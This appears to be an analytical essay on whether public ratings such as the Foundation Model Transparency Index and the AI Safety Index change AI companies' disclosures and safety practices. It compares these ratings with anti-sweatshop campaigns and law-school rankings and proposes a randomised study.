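In the 1990s activists campaigned against low pay at factories in Indonesia that made goods for Nike, Reebok, Adidas and other brands. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or industries before and after the campaigns began. They found large increases in real wages. The targeted firms also invested less and made lower profits, and small plants became more likely to close, but the campaigns had no significant effect on employment.

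Harrison and Scorse's earlier working paper, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), reports a 50 percent rise in real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants. The campaigns account for only part of that rise, because the figure also includes the effect of a higher legal minimum wage. Activists also targeted the suppliers of famous brands, and those suppliers might have raised wages anyway. And if the lowest-paying plants closed first, average pay at the remaining plants would have risen even if no worker's pay had.

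Still, of these studies, this one comes closest to what watchdogs hope to do. The campaigners had no legal power over the plants, and wages are much harder to fake than a policy document.

### How law schools learned the formula

U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools every year, partly by the test scores and undergraduate grades of their new students. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) found that almost all of the schools analysed the ranking to identify the figures they could most easily influence. Schools could then raise their rank without improving their teaching. Many set targets for test scores and grades and chose applicants to meet them, and some moved applicants with weaker scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine didn't count.

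This research relies heavily on interviews, so it explains how schools reacted much better than it measures how much harm they did. The schools weren't necessarily dishonest. A dean who ignored the ranking could lose students and donors to schools that responded to it.

AI developers can also raise their scores without the public learning the facts being scored. The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company a point for some facts the company doesn't have, as long as it says so and names the business that does. The rule is sensible because a company can't publish figures that only its cloud provider knows.

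### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from their training data to how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition and the two before it.

| Edition | Companies | Who prepared the evidence | Average score | Highest score |
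|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Companies may have responded to their first bad scores and then lost interest, but much of both changes has another explanation.

In 2024 the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Companies could earn points for information in these reports that they had never published before. On average, companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators. For three companies, including Writer and AI21 Labs, which both sell mainly to businesses, the new information accounted for about half their points.

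This is probably the best evidence that an index can get AI companies to disclose more. But the companies may have been responding to being asked rather than to a low score, since companies that had never been scored also filled in the form. Some answers also took little effort, such as when several companies clarified that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

The researchers rewrote the test for 2025, keeping only nine of the 100 indicators the same. Another 55 were new, and the rest were altered, split or merged. They also made some indicators harder to meet. A company used to get a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for. A company could therefore score lower than the year before even if it disclosed exactly the same information.

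The group of rated companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined it in 2025 and scored an average of 21.5. Without them, the overall average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the fall from 58.

The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 to seven. Those seven averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers had to prepare averaged 25. Preparing a report probably raises a company's score, but companies with more to show are presumably also more willing to prepare one. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. One company, which Wan and colleagues don't name, said that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, although the three companies with the highest scores all sell to other businesses.

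Some of the fall came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but a year later it disclosed none of these. Meta submitted a report both times, but its score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

### Disclosures that the Index can claim

When the researchers sent companies their provisional scores for 2025, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each. This raised the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Some of the increase must come from correcting graders' mistakes, but the researchers were in contact with the companies throughout and could tell when a company had disclosed something new.

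For example, eleven of the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored got zero for the security of their model weights. In the 2025 edition of the Index, eight of thirteen companies described how they prevent theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with some of those disclosures. The two counts cover different companies and use different criteria, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than it looks. But the direct contact makes it believable that the Index prompted some of the disclosures.

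This pressure seems to have a limit. The five companies in the middle of the 2025 ranking, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. IBM, which scored 95, and the other two leaders have customers who build products on their models and take on some of the risk, so they may be disclosing more because those customers ask them to. Private security companies joined ICoCA for much the same reason.

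### Amazon's 29 points

Six companies appear in all three editions. One of them, AI21 Labs, went from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. These are the scores of the other five, with most of the 2023 figures from Fortune (2023):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

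Amazon had the worst score in 2023 and gained 29 points the next year. The gain alone doesn't show that the rating shamed Amazon into being more open, though a watchdog might want to present it that way.

The other four companies gained about 7 points on average, so the new way of collecting evidence alone would probably have raised Amazon's score by a similar amount. Regression to the mean would add more. Nobody knows how much luck affects these scores, but suppose a company typically keeps 70 percent of its distance from the average from one edition to the next. Amazon was 26 points below the average of the five, so it would have gained about 8 points without doing anything. Together, these two effects would account for about 15 of the 29 points Amazon gained, leaving about 14.

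Not all of the remaining 14 points can be credited to the Index. Fortune noted in 2023 that the Amazon model was still in private preview. Companies usually publish usage rules and documentation when they release a product, and both earn points on the Index. Some of the 14 points may well reflect Amazon's response to an embarrassing score, but the published figures can't separate that effect from the effect of an ordinary product launch.

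The other companies fit the pattern only roughly. Anthropic started close to the average and gained 15 points, so it must have published more, benefited from the new method, or both. By 2025 the five companies' average was back to 38, and Meta had dropped from first place in 2023 to last.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

These are the overall grades from the four editions of the AI Safety Index:

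| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The four large American developers at the top have all improved on their first grades, but most of that improvement came in the first year. Between the last two editions, four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose.

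Small changes in these grades mean very little. Because the Future of Life Institute rounds down, OpenAI's 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 it needed to keep its C+, and Meta's 1.32 was just above the 1.3 it needed for a D+. One reviewer grading one domain a letter higher or lower could have changed either grade.

The institute has also changed the Index, which went from 42 indicators to 33, then 35 and now 37. The two added in 2026 cover serious incidents and military use, areas in which several companies did badly this year, so a company could lose marks for conduct that earlier editions didn't grade. The panel has changed too. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was a reviewer in 2024 but not in 2026. Z.ai's grade went from a D to an F, back to a D and then to a D-, and it never published a safety framework during that time.

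A steady grade can be hard to interpret because, even with a fixed standard, reviewers may reasonably expect more from a company whose models have become more dangerous. A company could then improve its practices every year and still receive the same grade.

### Laws and the end of xAI's cooperation

The institute lists Meta's more detailed safety framework as progress, along with Google DeepMind's update to its own framework, which added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models. It also notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Wan and colleagues link the new section on manipulation in Google's framework to the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk to manage. Some improvements that the Index rewards may therefore be responses to regulation.

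A watchdog may deserve part of the credit for a law if legislators used its reports. Wan and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress drew on the first Transparency Index. But in such cases the rating worked through a government, and a company's score after the law takes effect can't show whether the rating would have worked without government action.

xAI answered the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition but not for the next one, and its grade fell from a D to an F. The silence probably explains only part of the fall. Its score dropped by at least 0.35, from 1.0 or more to 0.65, whereas losing a whole letter in information sharing, the domain that counts survey participation, costs only 0.17. Survey answers can help a company in other domains as well, so staying silent may have cost xAI more than that, but reviewers also had reports of Grok's abusive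 images to consider and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

xAI may have thought the survey wasn't worth the effort, since it had cooperated and still got a D. If low scorers conclude that cooperating doesn't help them, raters will gradually lose evidence on the companies they most need to examine, and those companies' grades will fall for reasons that have little to do with safety.

No company seems to have publicly credited the AI Safety Index with a change in its conduct. Companies rarely admit to giving in to pressure, so this isn't strong evidence that the Index has no effect. Its clearest effect is the survey answers, which companies wrote only because the institute asked. The answers gave the public new information, but answering presumably didn't itself change any company's conduct.

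### A study that could isolate the effect

The usual way to test whether ratings change companies would be to rate some companies, chosen at random, and not the others. There are too few large AI developers for that, and the unrated ones would read their rivals' ratings anyway. It would be better to choose the indicators at random.

Researchers could write 100 indicators and fix their definitions in advance. For each company, they would randomly choose half the indicators, publish the company's results on those, and keep its other results secret for a year. Then they would score all 100 again, using graders who didn't know which results had been published.

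Suppose companies satisfied 40 percent of the published indicators and 40 percent of the secret ones at the start, and a year later satisfied 52 percent of the published indicators and 46 percent of the secret ones. New laws, competition and regression to the mean should affect both sets equally, so they would explain a six-point rise in each. The other six points for the published indicators would be the effect of publication. Someone who compared only the published scores from the two years could have attributed all 12 points to the rating.

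The practical difficulties look manageable. A company that improves its disclosure on one question about training data may also improve on a related secret question, which would hide some of the effect, so the researchers should draw whole topics instead of single indicators. The Transparency Index has 18 topics and 13 companies, which would give 234 combinations, enough to detect a large effect but perhaps not a small one. The researchers could also ask companies privately about some of the unpublished topics to find out whether asking alone gets an answer.

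A watchdog that knows of a serious safety failure shouldn't keep it secret for the sake of an experiment. The researchers would have to exclude urgent findings from the random draw, so the study couldn't show how companies respond to the most alarming ones.

A study of disclosures also can't show that anyone has become safer. To find that out, the researchers could do the same thing with tests of how models behave, publishing a company's results on half of the tests and withholding the rest. If the company's next model improved only on the published tests, the company would have done what the law schools did. If the model improved about equally on both halves, the cause might be better training in general, and the researchers would need a group of companies with no published results to tell whether the ratings contributed.
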